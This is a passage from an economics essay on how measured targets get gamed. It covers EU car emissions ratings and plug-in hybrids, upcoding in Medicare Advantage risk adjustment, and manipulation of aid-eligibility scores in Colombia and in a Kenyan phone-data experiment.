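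Reynaert and Sallee estimated what European buyers wanted from cars, then simulated honest and dishonest compliance with the emissions limit. Honest manufacturers complied by selling more of their efficient models, which pushed people into cars they liked less. When manufacturers gamed the test instead, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost by choosing cars based on misleading labels. This ratio held over a wide range of assumptions, and buyers gained on balance even when the labels completely fooled them.

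Reynaert and Sallee make clear that this result leaves out climate damage. It also depends on the limit being costly to meet. If manufacturers could have complied cheaply, gaming would have saved them little, and buyers would have received less to offset the harm from misleading labels. Governments also lost tax revenue, because they taxed a car rated at 100 g/km on that figure even if it emitted more on the road. Honest manufacturers were at a disadvantage too. In the simulations, the emissions policy roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while its rivals complied honestly.

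Car buyers and manufacturers could therefore both benefit from a test that officials knew was inaccurate, which may help explain why it lasted until 2017.

### A new test and a meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure. Two years earlier, the ICCT had predicted that this would roughly halve the gap between laboratory and real-world results but might contain new loopholes. The new test narrowed the gap for ordinary cars by more than predicted. In the German fuel logs, it fell from 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016 to about 11 or 12 per cent for those registered between 2021 and 2023, though it was slowly rising again.

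The EU also stopped relying on volunteers for data on how much fuel cars use on the road. Since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read the meter during repairs if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Manufacturers pass the records to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

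A meter makes gaming harder, because a manufacturer can prepare one car for a laboratory test but would have to falsify readings across a whole fleet. Gaming is still possible because manufacturers build the meters and collect most of the data, although they have to prove that the meters are accurate.

The first official release covered 7 per cent of the cars registered in 2021. CarExpert's *The green tech that’s more than three times dirtier* reported that petrol cars emitted 23.7 per cent more CO2 than their ratings and diesels 18.1 per cent more. Díaz and colleagues later analysed records for almost 8 million cars.

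| Year of registration | Gap for combustion-engine cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

If every car emits 18 per cent more than its rating, the gap does little harm to the tax, because cleaner cars are still taxed less and officials can adjust the rates. Under the old test, however, the gap kept growing, so reductions in rated emissions were not matched on the road. The same thing is now happening with plug-in hybrids.

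### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its rating depends on the utility factor, the official share of its distance that it covers on electricity. If driving on electricity produced no CO2 at all, the rating would be

(1 − u) × E,

where u is the utility factor and E is what the car emits when it runs on its engine. With u at 80 per cent and E at 150 g/km, the rating is 30 g/km. Grigolon, Park and Remmy (2025) found that plug-in hybrids cover only half as much distance on electricity as official values suggest. If the true share is 40 per cent, the car emits 90 g/km, three times its rating, even though the laboratory measured the engine perfectly.

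The latest official data cover cars registered in 2024. In September 2026 the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) published *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of meter readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids. According to T&E, the cars emitted an average of 145 g/km, against a rating of 24. The previous year's cars emitted 138 g/km, against a rating of 28. T&E wants faster adoption of fully electric cars, but the figures come from the European Environment Agency.

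The ratio of road emissions to the official rating rose from about five to six in a year, but this overstates how much worse the cars became, because most of the rise came from the fall in the rating. If road emissions had stayed at 138 g/km, the lower rating alone would have raised the ratio to 5.75. Road emissions did rise, by 5 per cent, while the rating fell by about 15 per cent. The 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 per cent less than conventional cars.

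Low ratings help manufacturers meet the fleet limits, and Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) notes that plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to this. A plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km and a petrol car rated at 164 g/km have an average rating of 94 g/km. On the road, the pair average about 170 g/km if the petrol car exceeds its rating by 19 per cent.

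This helps explain why, in the ICCT's figures, the average rating of new cars other than zero-emission ones fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but their estimated road emissions fell by only 1 per cent. The true fall in road emissions was probably somewhat larger, because Díaz and colleagues used drivers' logs for 2018 and meters for 2023, and the meters show a wider gap between ratings and road emissions for the same years.

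The gap between rated and real emissions has narrowed for ordinary cars but opened up for plug-in hybrids. Plug-in hybrids made up 9.7 per cent of new cars in 2025 and fully electric cars 18.9 per cent, according to the European Environment Agency. If the gaps per car were about the same as in the latest data, plug-in hybrids accounted for nearly two fifths of the CO2 missing from that year's ratings. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reported an ICCT estimate that each year's new plug-in hybrids will emit about 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO2 over their lifetimes, assuming each car travels 240,000 kilometres.

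Unlike the old gap, this one arises even when manufacturers do not tape up car doors for the test, because the formula assumes that owners charge their cars more than they do. Like the tax on diesels, the rating omits a factor, and the taxes and fleet limits make it profitable to sell cars that benefit from the omission.

### The postponed correction

Officials can correct the formula with data from the meters. T&E describes a first cut in the utility factor that took effect in 2025 for newly registered types and in 2026 for existing models. The cut will raise ratings and shrink the ratio even if nobody charges their car more often, so a smaller ratio for 2026 cars would be weak evidence of cleaner driving.

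A second cut was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars that can travel at least 80 kilometres on electricity, as Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reported. EU governments and the European Parliament could still object, but three of the Parliament's committees had already backed keeping the current method until the end of 2029 for plug-in hybrids made in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

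The Commission argued that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest and encourage them to build cars with a longer electric range. A longer range lets people drive further without petrol only if they charge the battery. T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 5 per cent more on the road than those registered in 2021, although their average electric range was 25 per cent longer. This suggests that the 80-kilometre condition rewards another laboratory figure that is a poor guide to emissions on the road.

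A fuel tax needs no emissions rating, because the driver pays tax on every litre. Grigolon and colleagues found that when fuel prices rose, owners of plug-in hybrids charged their cars more and did not cut their mileage in proportion. But a fuel tax gives little incentive to company-car drivers whose employers pay for their petrol, and it taxes each litre of diesel at the same rate whether the car emits a lot of nitrogen oxides or very little.

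## Paying American health insurers by predicted cost

The American government pays private insurers to cover people on Medicare, its health programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The payment for each member depends heavily on a formula that predicts what that member will cost, mainly from the illnesses on the member's record, which the insurer submits.

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. In the private alternative, Medicare Advantage, it pays an insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage had 34.9 million members in 2025, or 55 per cent of those eligible, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The report projects that the government will pay Medicare Advantage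 insurers $615 billion in 2026.

If the government paid insurers the same amount for every member, insurers would make money by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The government therefore uses risk adjustment, paying more for members who are likely to cost more. It wants to pay according to how ill people are, but it can observe only recorded illnesses.

### From diagnosis to payment

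When a member sees a doctor, the doctor records codes for the conditions involved. The insurer sends the codes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS sorts them into groups of conditions with similar treatment costs. If a patient has codes for several stages of one disease, CMS counts only the most severe.

Each group has a weight. CMS estimates the weights with a regression, a statistical method for working out how much each factor adds to cost. The regression uses the diagnoses of traditional Medicare patients in one year to predict their costs in the next. A member's weights add up to a risk score, which is 1 for the average patient in traditional Medicare. CMS multiplies the score by the insurer's base rate, which depends on the insurer's bid and on local costs in traditional Medicare.

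KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a guide from a health policy research organisation, uses an invented patient as an example. He is 73, his insurer has a base rate of $12,000 a year, and he was treated last year for diabetes and heart failure. The insurer reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
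| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Having both diabetes and heart failure | 0.112 |
| **Total without the extra code** | **1.034** |
| Morbid obesity | 0.186 |
| **Total with the extra code** | **1.220** |

(KFF prints the weight for heart failure as 0.336, but its total is correct only with 0.360.)

CMS divides the total by 1.067, which keeps the average score at 1 from year to year, and then takes off 5.9 per cent to allow for insurers' heavier coding. Without the extra code, the insurer receives

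$12,000 × (1.034 ÷ 1.067) × 0.941 = $10,943.

With the code it receives $12,911. It gains $1,968 for the year, even if it spends nothing on treating the man's obesity.

### How true diagnoses lead to overpayment

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the same patient would have on record in traditional Medicare. Some of it is fraud, but the government can overpay an insurer even when every diagnosis is true.

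A doctor in traditional Medicare usually earns the same whether she lists one illness or five, so doctors leave many illnesses unrecorded. Suppose 100 patients each cost $8,000 a year, plus another $5,000 for each of the 20 with kidney disease, for a total of $900,000. If doctors record the disease in only ten of the 20, the other ten are counted among the patients without it and raise that group's average cost to $8,556. The regression therefore predicts $8,556 for every patient and adds $4,444 for a kidney code. Its predictions for these 100 patients add up to their actual total cost of $900,000.

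Now suppose an insurer has 100 identical patients and finds all 20 cases. It receives $8,556 for each patient and $4,444 for each code, a total of $944,444, which is 5 per cent more than the patients cost. The basic amount already included the cost of the unrecorded cases, so the insurer collects for them again when it records them.

The real error may be larger. Doctors with no financial reason to record a condition probably record it more often when it is severe, so the weight reflects the cost of severe cases. An insurer that searches harder for diagnoses will receive the same weight for mild cases too.

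The formula assumes that people with the same codes are equally ill in both programmes, which *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* calls its core assumption. Codes predicted costs well among patients whose doctors had little reason to add extra codes. Once CMS paid insurers by these codes, insurers had a reason to add more, and the relationship between codes and costs changed much as Goodhart would have expected.

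### Separating coding from illness

Higher scores in Medicare Advantage could come from upcoding or from sicker people choosing private insurers. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated the two explanations using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they were in.

If sick people move from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, the average score rises among the insurer's members and falls among those who stay in traditional Medicare. The county's average stays the same, because the same people live there. But if insurers record more illness for the same people, the county's average rises as more residents join. For example, if another 10 per cent of residents join and the county's average rises by 0.6 per cent, joining must raise a person's score by about 6 per cent.

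Geruso and Layton found that private insurers' members had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. This estimate would be too high if people were also becoming sicker in the counties where private insurers grew fastest, but they concluded that worsening health did not explain the increase.

The University of Texas's news service, UT News (2015), reported that the insurers most closely integrated with doctors had the highest scores. An insurer wants more codes, but doctors have to record them, and an insurer that owns a practice can make sure its doctors share the gain. MedPAC cites a more recent working paper by Meyers and colleagues that followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices. The patients' scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and 35 per cent within five, but they used no more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions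 did not rise.

### $22 billion for coding and $57 billion for selection

MedPAC uses a simpler method than Geruso and Layton. It compares people who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution, and it attributes any remaining difference in average scores to coding. Using this method, it projected that private insurers' scores in 2026 would be about 10 per cent too high before the 5.9 per cent cut and 4 per cent too high after it. That 4 per cent is worth $22 billion, down from $38 billion in 2023.

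MedPAC attributes a further $57 billion in 2026 to favourable selection, which occurs when the people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict. Two women may have identical diagnosis codes even though one goes to the doctor much less often. If she is also the more likely to join a private plan, the insurer gains even if nobody adds a code.

To measure selection, MedPAC looks at what people cost in traditional Medicare before they switched to a private insurer, when the insurer's coding could not yet have affected their scores. It estimates that in 2023 private insurers' members would have cost traditional Medicare 9 per cent less than predicted. To reach this estimate, MedPAC applies its results for switchers to people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* questions that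 step because the two groups differ in ways that affect spending. MedPAC cites two studies that found even stronger selection among people who joined as soon as they could.

Selection arises because the formula omits something, and CMS can detect the omission in old records. Insurers code more heavily in response to the payments, and could still do so if the formula's weights were perfect for traditional Medicare. The two effects add up to $79 billion, but MedPAC estimates the total overpayment at $76 billion because payments would have been about $3 billion below the cost of traditional Medicare without either effect.

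### The insurers' reply

Insurers argue that they record illnesses that traditional Medicare misses. Better Medicare Alliance (2022), an industry-backed group, said that accurate records help insurers understand what care their members need. This is plausible, and MedPAC agrees that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out many diagnoses. But the kidney example shows that the higher payments can still be wrong.

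The extra codes may also not always reflect extra illness. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private insurers' members than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was more common. Yet in the payment data, insurers reported obesity almost twice as often as traditional Medicare did. MedPAC also found 5.7 million conditions in the 2022 records that appeared only in health risk assessments, which are check-ups or home visits based partly on a questionnaire. No doctor or hospital had treated the patients for those conditions that year.

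The industry also argues that MedPAC exaggerates the problem. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) contrasted MedPAC's figure of 10 per cent with an estimate of 1.5 to 2 per cent from officials at CMS. These figures measure different things. The officials took data from 2022, applied a new formula that CMS did not fully adopt until 2026, and subtracted the 5.9 per cent cut. MedPAC's closest equivalent is its figure of 4 per cent for 2026, which KFF considers consistent with the officials' estimate because coding tends to grow over time.

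The officials had also assumed that insurers would not change their coding in response to the new formula, so the low estimate is in effect a static costing of the reform. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, warned that this assumption probably overstated how well the formula would work.

Insurers have a better case against MedPAC's forecasts. In March 2025, MedPAC said that scores that year would be 16 per cent too high before CMS cut them, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12 per cent. CMS's decision to keep the cut at 5.9 per cent was weak evidence against the first estimate, because that is the minimum the law allows and CMS has never gone above it. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, had argued that the decision effectively rebutted the estimate.

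Buck also complained that a change of method had nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayment for 2024. Much of that increase probably came from including selection, which is a good reason to report the sums for selection and coding separately. Several recent studies have produced slightly higher estimates for coding alone than MedPAC's. One, reported in the managed-care journal AJMC (2025), put the extra payments for 2021 at $33 billion, compared with MedPAC's $21 billion, and found that 42 per cent went to UnitedHealth Group.

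### An equal cut for unequal coders

Congress has required CMS to reduce private insurers' scores since 2010. The cut began at 3.41 per cent and reached 5.9 per cent in 2018. MedPAC calculates that CMS would have needed a 9.3 per cent cut to offset the average effect of coding in 2026.

Even a cut of the right average size would be unfair, because insurers code very differently. In KFF's hypothetical example, an insurer would receive $11,629 for a patient if there were no cut and no extra code. With the cut, an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare receives $686 less, while one that adds the obesity code receives $1,282 more. An honest insurer therefore has a reason to look for more codes to break even. In 2024 about half of the insurers MedPAC studied, with 16 per cent of members, coded so lightly that the cut left them worse off. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 per cent above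 the level in traditional Medicare.

Coding also distorts competition for members. If an insurer bids less than the maximum the government will pay, it receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it uses mainly for extra benefits such as dental care. MedPAC compares three hypothetical insurers that spend the same on the same patients. The first has an average quality rating and a risk score of 0.97, and receives a rebate of $15 per member a month. The second raises its score to 1.03 by coding more and receives $52. The third keeps its score at 0.97 but earns the top quality rating, and receives $49. The second can offer more extra benefits than the third, despite its lower quality rating.

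### Changing the formula

Geruso argued in 2015 that CMS should give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. CMS did this on a large scale with V28, a new version of the formula that it phased in from 2024 to 2026. V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes and gave three categories of diabetes the same weight, so insurers could no longer earn more by recording diabetes complications.

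The first results were good. MedPAC estimates that private insurers' scores in 2024 would have been about 18 per cent too high under the old formula and 9 per cent too high under V28. V28 generally reduced scores most for insurers that coded most heavily, but its effects were uneven. Three insurers whose scores were between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent too high under the old formula had scores 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent too high under V28.

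Insurers had warned that lower payments would mean fewer benefits. According to KFF, an analysis of the first two years found that insurers passed on only 17 to 24 per cent of the expected reduction in payments through lower benefits or higher charges.

These gains may shrink as insurers learn which codes still raise their payments. After CMS removed some codes in an earlier revision, MedPAC saw coding grow faster between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly allow for a similar reaction to V28, and in a conference presentation MedPAC (2026) warned that the results could change as insurers adapt. Removing codes also gives insurers a reason to avoid patients who really do have the dropped conditions, if those patients cost more than the formula now predicts.

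### Audits

CMS can check whether a patient's medical record supports a diagnosis, and demand money back if the record does not. For years it did little of this. It recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts with insurers through its audits of payments for 2007, and it audited none of the payments for the next three years. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract.

In 2023, CMS made a rule that let it apply the error rate in a sample of a contract's members to a larger group of them, which would greatly increase the sums it could recover. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had not followed the proper procedure. CMS has appealed.

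One issue in the case was that some codes in traditional Medicare are also unsupported. These codes lower the weights, because the regression mixes people who have the condition with people who do not. An insurer that must repay the money for every unsupported code can therefore argue that the weights are too low for the codes that remain. CMS promised in 2012 to allow for this, but left the allowance out of the 2023 rule.

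Even perfect audits cannot remove most of the incentive to upcode. They catch false or undocumented diagnoses, but the insurer in the kidney example would pass an audit.

### Chart reviews and artificial intelligence

In a chart review, an insurer searches medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not report. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only this way brought insurers $24 billion in 2023. Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched for diagnoses to add but did not check for wrong ones to remove.

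From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that are "unlinked", meaning that the insurer has not tied them to a particular visit. It will make an exception for people who switch insurers. CMS expects the change to reduce payments by 1.5 per cent. But according to KFF, only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 were unlinked, and insurers may now try harder to link each diagnosis to a visit.

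The think tank Brookings (2026) cited estimates that unlinked reviews had raised average scores by 1.8 per cent as of 2021. If that effect has not grown much, CMS must be assuming that insurers will recover only a small part of the loss. Brookings also suggested that a larger across-the-board cut could reduce overpayment without giving insurers a reason to spend money on linking.

AI could make chart reviews much cheaper. The obesity code in KFF's example is worth almost $2,000. At a hypothetical $40 per chart, a nurse's reviews would break even if about one chart in 50 produced such a code. If software did the same work for $2 per chart, about one in 1,000 would be enough.

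Insurers use such tools, but there is little evidence of how much difference they make. KFF reported in July 2026 that chart reviews sometimes involve AI. MedPAC's 2026 report said that some insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to raise revenue, but it relied on company material from 2020. Neither source estimated how many codes AI had added.

The overall figures show no surge so far. Under the old formula, the gap between private and traditional scores grew by 0.7 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, less than half the average annual growth since 2019. But 2024 scores depend on 2023 diagnoses, so they would not reflect tools that insurers have adopted since then.

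CMS also uses prediction to choose whom to audit. In its audits of payments made in 2019, it is concentrating on the tenth of members in each contract whose scores would fall most after an audit, according to its model. Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, proposed ranking whole contracts by how heavily insurers code, which could help CMS decide which contracts to examine first.

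### Would a better prediction help?

A machine-learning model might predict costs more accurately than the current regression, because it could find combinations of conditions that CMS has not thought to include. That could reduce the overpayment from selection. But if the model were trained on diagnoses in traditional Medicare, CMS would still overpay insurers that recorded more diagnoses, and the model might give weight to obscure codes that are easy to add.

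CMS could instead fit the formula to private insurers' own records, an approach that *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* tests. In the kidney example, if insurers record all 20 cases, the fitted formula would pay $8,000 for each patient plus $5,000 for each code, and the total would be correct. But an insurer that found only half of its cases would then receive $850,000 for patients who cost $900,000. Each insurer would still gain by coding more than its rivals, and MedPAC warns that the insurers' records are incomplete.

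CMS dropped a proposed new version of the formula for 2027 and will keep using traditional Medicare data, with diagnoses from 2018 and costs from 2019, as Becker's reported in *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*.

CMS could also predict risk from information that is harder for insurers to change. KFF lists prescriptions, clinical data from electronic health records, and patients' answers to surveys. An insurer can add a diagnosis code without treating anyone, but it has to pay for at least part of an unnecessary prescription. Survey answers come from patients rather than insurers, and CMS could collect them in the same way in both programmes. They might also show which people avoid doctors. Diagnosis codes miss this avoidance, which may explain part of the $57 billion.

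## Choosing who gets aid by a score: Colombia and Kenya

Governments of poorer countries often cannot observe household income because many people work informally and leave no tax record. Some therefore decide who gets aid using a score based on things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as housing, water supply and schooling. These scores have the same weakness as the diagnoses that American insurers submit, because the people who supply the information can gain by changing it. In Colombia, local officials seem to have done the most manipulation. In Kenya, three economists paid people to manipulate a score based on how they used their phones, and tested whether a rule designed with manipulation in mind would perform better.

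### A break at 47 points

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began door-to-door interviews in poorer neighbourhoods for SISBEN, the System of Beneficiary Selection. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, income and household members into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, a range of other benefits. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

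Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the urban records from 1994 to 2003, which covered about 18 million people, roughly 40 per cent of Colombia's population.

If nobody interferes with a score like this, about as many people should have 48 points as 47. In the early years there was no clear break at the threshold. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than at or just below it, and this break grew over the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no such break.

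Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers that the program used to calculate them. To find suspicious records, they looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. One municipality had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but they all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled all their records.

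Altogether, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below the threshold, compared with half of those in the 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. The flagged records are only about 2 per cent of the total, but the method misses anyone who altered families' answers one at a time. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a broader estimate from a later version of the study, which put the manipulation at 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

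### Mayors and elections

Households could cheat too, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children. But one family could not have produced identical answers for 45,000 people, so Camacho and Conover concentrated on local politicians.

At first, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. Municipalities conducted unusually large numbers of interviews around the mayoral elections of the mid-1990s, especially before the 1997 election. This was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. After 1998, when people had learned that they needed a low score and officials knew how to produce one, these surges disappeared and the break at 47 appeared.

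Camacho and Conover modelled a politician who lowers scores to win votes. The share of scores he lowers equals the benefit divided by the cost, and the benefit is greater when the election is close. They compared the break at 47 in the six months before each election with the winner's margin in the previous election. A margin about 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) narrower went with a break 0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations larger. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or plan to run for another post.

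This effect is modest. The analysis follows the same municipalities over time, so permanent differences between them can't explain it, though something else may have changed along with political competition. There is weaker evidence that the break was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where a politician was more likely to get caught.

Colombia replaced the score in the early 2000s, but Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulated the second version too. The government kept the formula for the third version secret. The fourth, in place since 2021, estimates household income with machine learning. Secrecy makes it harder to work out which answers lower a score, but a clerk who knows that one family qualifies can copy its answers into another family's record without understanding the formula.

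### What it costs to change a score

A simple model shows when manipulation spoils a score and when it is only a nuisance. Suppose that an aid programme pays £1 for each point, and that each unit of some recorded feature adds b points. A person who shifts the feature by m units gains bm. Suppose that the shift costs her (c/2)m², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. She will stop when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at

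m = b/c.

Her score then rises by b × b/c, or b²/c. She has spent half of that gain on the manipulation.

A feature with twice the weight causes four times the inflation, because people shift it twice as far and each unit of the shift counts double. This gives officials a reason to spread the weight across features. If two features are equally informative and equally hard to change, giving each a weight of 1 inflates the total by 2/c, while using only one of them with a weight of 2 inflates it by 4/c.

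If raising a score is equally hard for everyone, every score rises by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, and officials can subtract the increase, so the aid still goes to those who should get it. But people have wasted money and effort raising their scores.

If a feature is easier for some people to change than for others, their ranking can change. Suppose the feature measures need, and its natural value is 5 for Ana and 6 for Luis. With a weight of 2, they would score 10 and 12 if neither changed it. Ana finds the feature easy to change (c = 1), so she raises it by 2 and scores 14. Luis finds it harder (c = 4), so he raises it by 0.5 and scores only 13. Ana now ranks above Luis although he is needier, and subtracting the same number from both scores would not correct this. With a weight of 1, Ana would score 6 and Luis 6.25, so Luis would still rank higher.

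In this model people gain from every extra point, but SISBEN had a cut-off, so a family already below 47 gained nothing from a lower score. A family just above the cut-off had the most to gain from a small change, which tends to produce a cluster of scores on one side. Manipulating a score also took different amounts of effort for officials and households. A family that wants to look poorer may have to hide its belongings, but a clerk can change ten answers almost as easily as one.

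Households can easily change some of their answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian experiment in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. People then reported 16 per cent fewer of them in a follow-up survey.

### Goodhart on penalised regression

Statisticians often shrink the weights in a formula by adding a penalty for large ones. They do this because a formula fitted to a small sample may pick up chance patterns, which is a separate problem from cheating. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Lasso regression penalises the sum of their absolute values and tends to set some weights to zero.

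In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart showed that these penalties can also limit the damage from manipulation. They assumed that the statistician fits the formula to clean data, that people manipulate their features only once the formula is in use, and that the statistician knows what manipulation costs them.

If the costs are quadratic, like the (c/2)m² above, the error from manipulation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the quantity ridge regression penalises. In the example with two features, the squared weights add up to 2 when the official spreads the weight across both features and 4 when she relies on one.

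Lasso fits an extreme case in which anyone can shift a feature by one unit with almost no effort but cannot shift it further. Everyone then shifts each feature by one unit whatever its weight, so the inflation is proportional to the plain sum of the weights, and spreading the weight over two features no longer reduces it.

Neither penalty is right if the difficulty of changing a value depends on the percentage change. Someone who makes 100 calls a week could then add ten as easily as someone who makes ten could add one. People with high values would change them more, so the official would have to reduce the weights instead of subtracting a constant. Hennessy and Goodhart proposed a procedure that works in both this case and the earlier one, if the statistician knows how hard the values are to change. For each possible set of weights, the statistician works out how people would respond, then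 judges the weights by how well they predict after that response.

Cross-validation, the usual check on a formula, would miss the problem. A statistician fits the formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest, but nobody in either part had a reason to manipulate anything. A formula can therefore pass this test and fail as soon as money depends on it. Even if the statistician corrects the predictions perfectly, people may still spend too much on manipulation that gains them nothing, unless she counts their costs when she chooses the penalty.

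The method assumes that officials know how hard it is for people to change each item on a form. Officials rarely know this, and the difficulty may differ from person to person.

### An app that paid people to seem rich

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured these costs in a field experiment. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as how many calls they made and when, but not what they said or wrote.

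The app imitated those of Kenya's digital lenders, which use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Borrowers had already learned to manipulate the lenders' formulas. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person. Participants received a new offer each week. In control weeks they got a fixed payment regardless of how they used their phones, which let the researchers record their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

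In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as a certain type of person, for example a high earner or an intelligent person. Some participants learned only which type to resemble. Others also saw the payment formula in plain words and had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus another 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

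A short experiment might miss tricks that people would discover over several years. To reduce this problem, the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined.

### Texts are cheap and calls are not

The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate the manipulation costs. In the model, a person shifts a behaviour by b/c, so the researchers could work out c from how much people changed their behaviour when the payment changed. The estimated cost was about 0.035 for texts sent, which means that a payment of 1 cent a text would lead the average person to send about 29 more a week. The cost for calls was 0.48, so the same payment would lead to only two more.

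Participants found incoming communications harder to change than outgoing ones, because other people had to cooperate. They could hardly change their average call length. Those who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation 9 per cent easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Such differences can distort a ranking, as the case of Ana and Luis showed.

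The ordinary formula, a lasso, minimised the average of (y − a − bx)², where y is the right payment, x is the person's natural behaviour and a is a constant. The robust formula minimised the average of

[y − a − b(x + b/c)]²,

which replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the formula itself would produce. This is close to Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure, except that the researchers had to estimate the costs and allowed them to differ between people. They limited both formulas to three features so that participants could read them on a small screen. The table shows the two formulas for guessing who had a high income.

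| Behaviour | Manipulation cost, c | Ordinary weight (cents) | Robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6 pm to 10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

People with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust formula kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters. According to the model, the ordinary formula would lead the average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust one about three fewer, counting only the effect of its weight on texts. The model did not account for participants responding less to penalties than to rewards, so it may overstate the manipulation of texts.

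### What happened when people saw the formula

The table shows the average results for all the types that participants had to imitate. The error is the root mean squared error, a typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid.

| Situation | Error of ordinary rule | Error of robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, when nobody had a reason to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
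| People paid, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People paid, formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a published formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. A published robust rule had an error 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret ordinary rule, so switching to it removed 59 per cent of the increase in error caused by publication. Publishing the robust rule raised its own error by about 11 per cent. In the 2020 version, which used less data, the corresponding increase was about 8 per cent.

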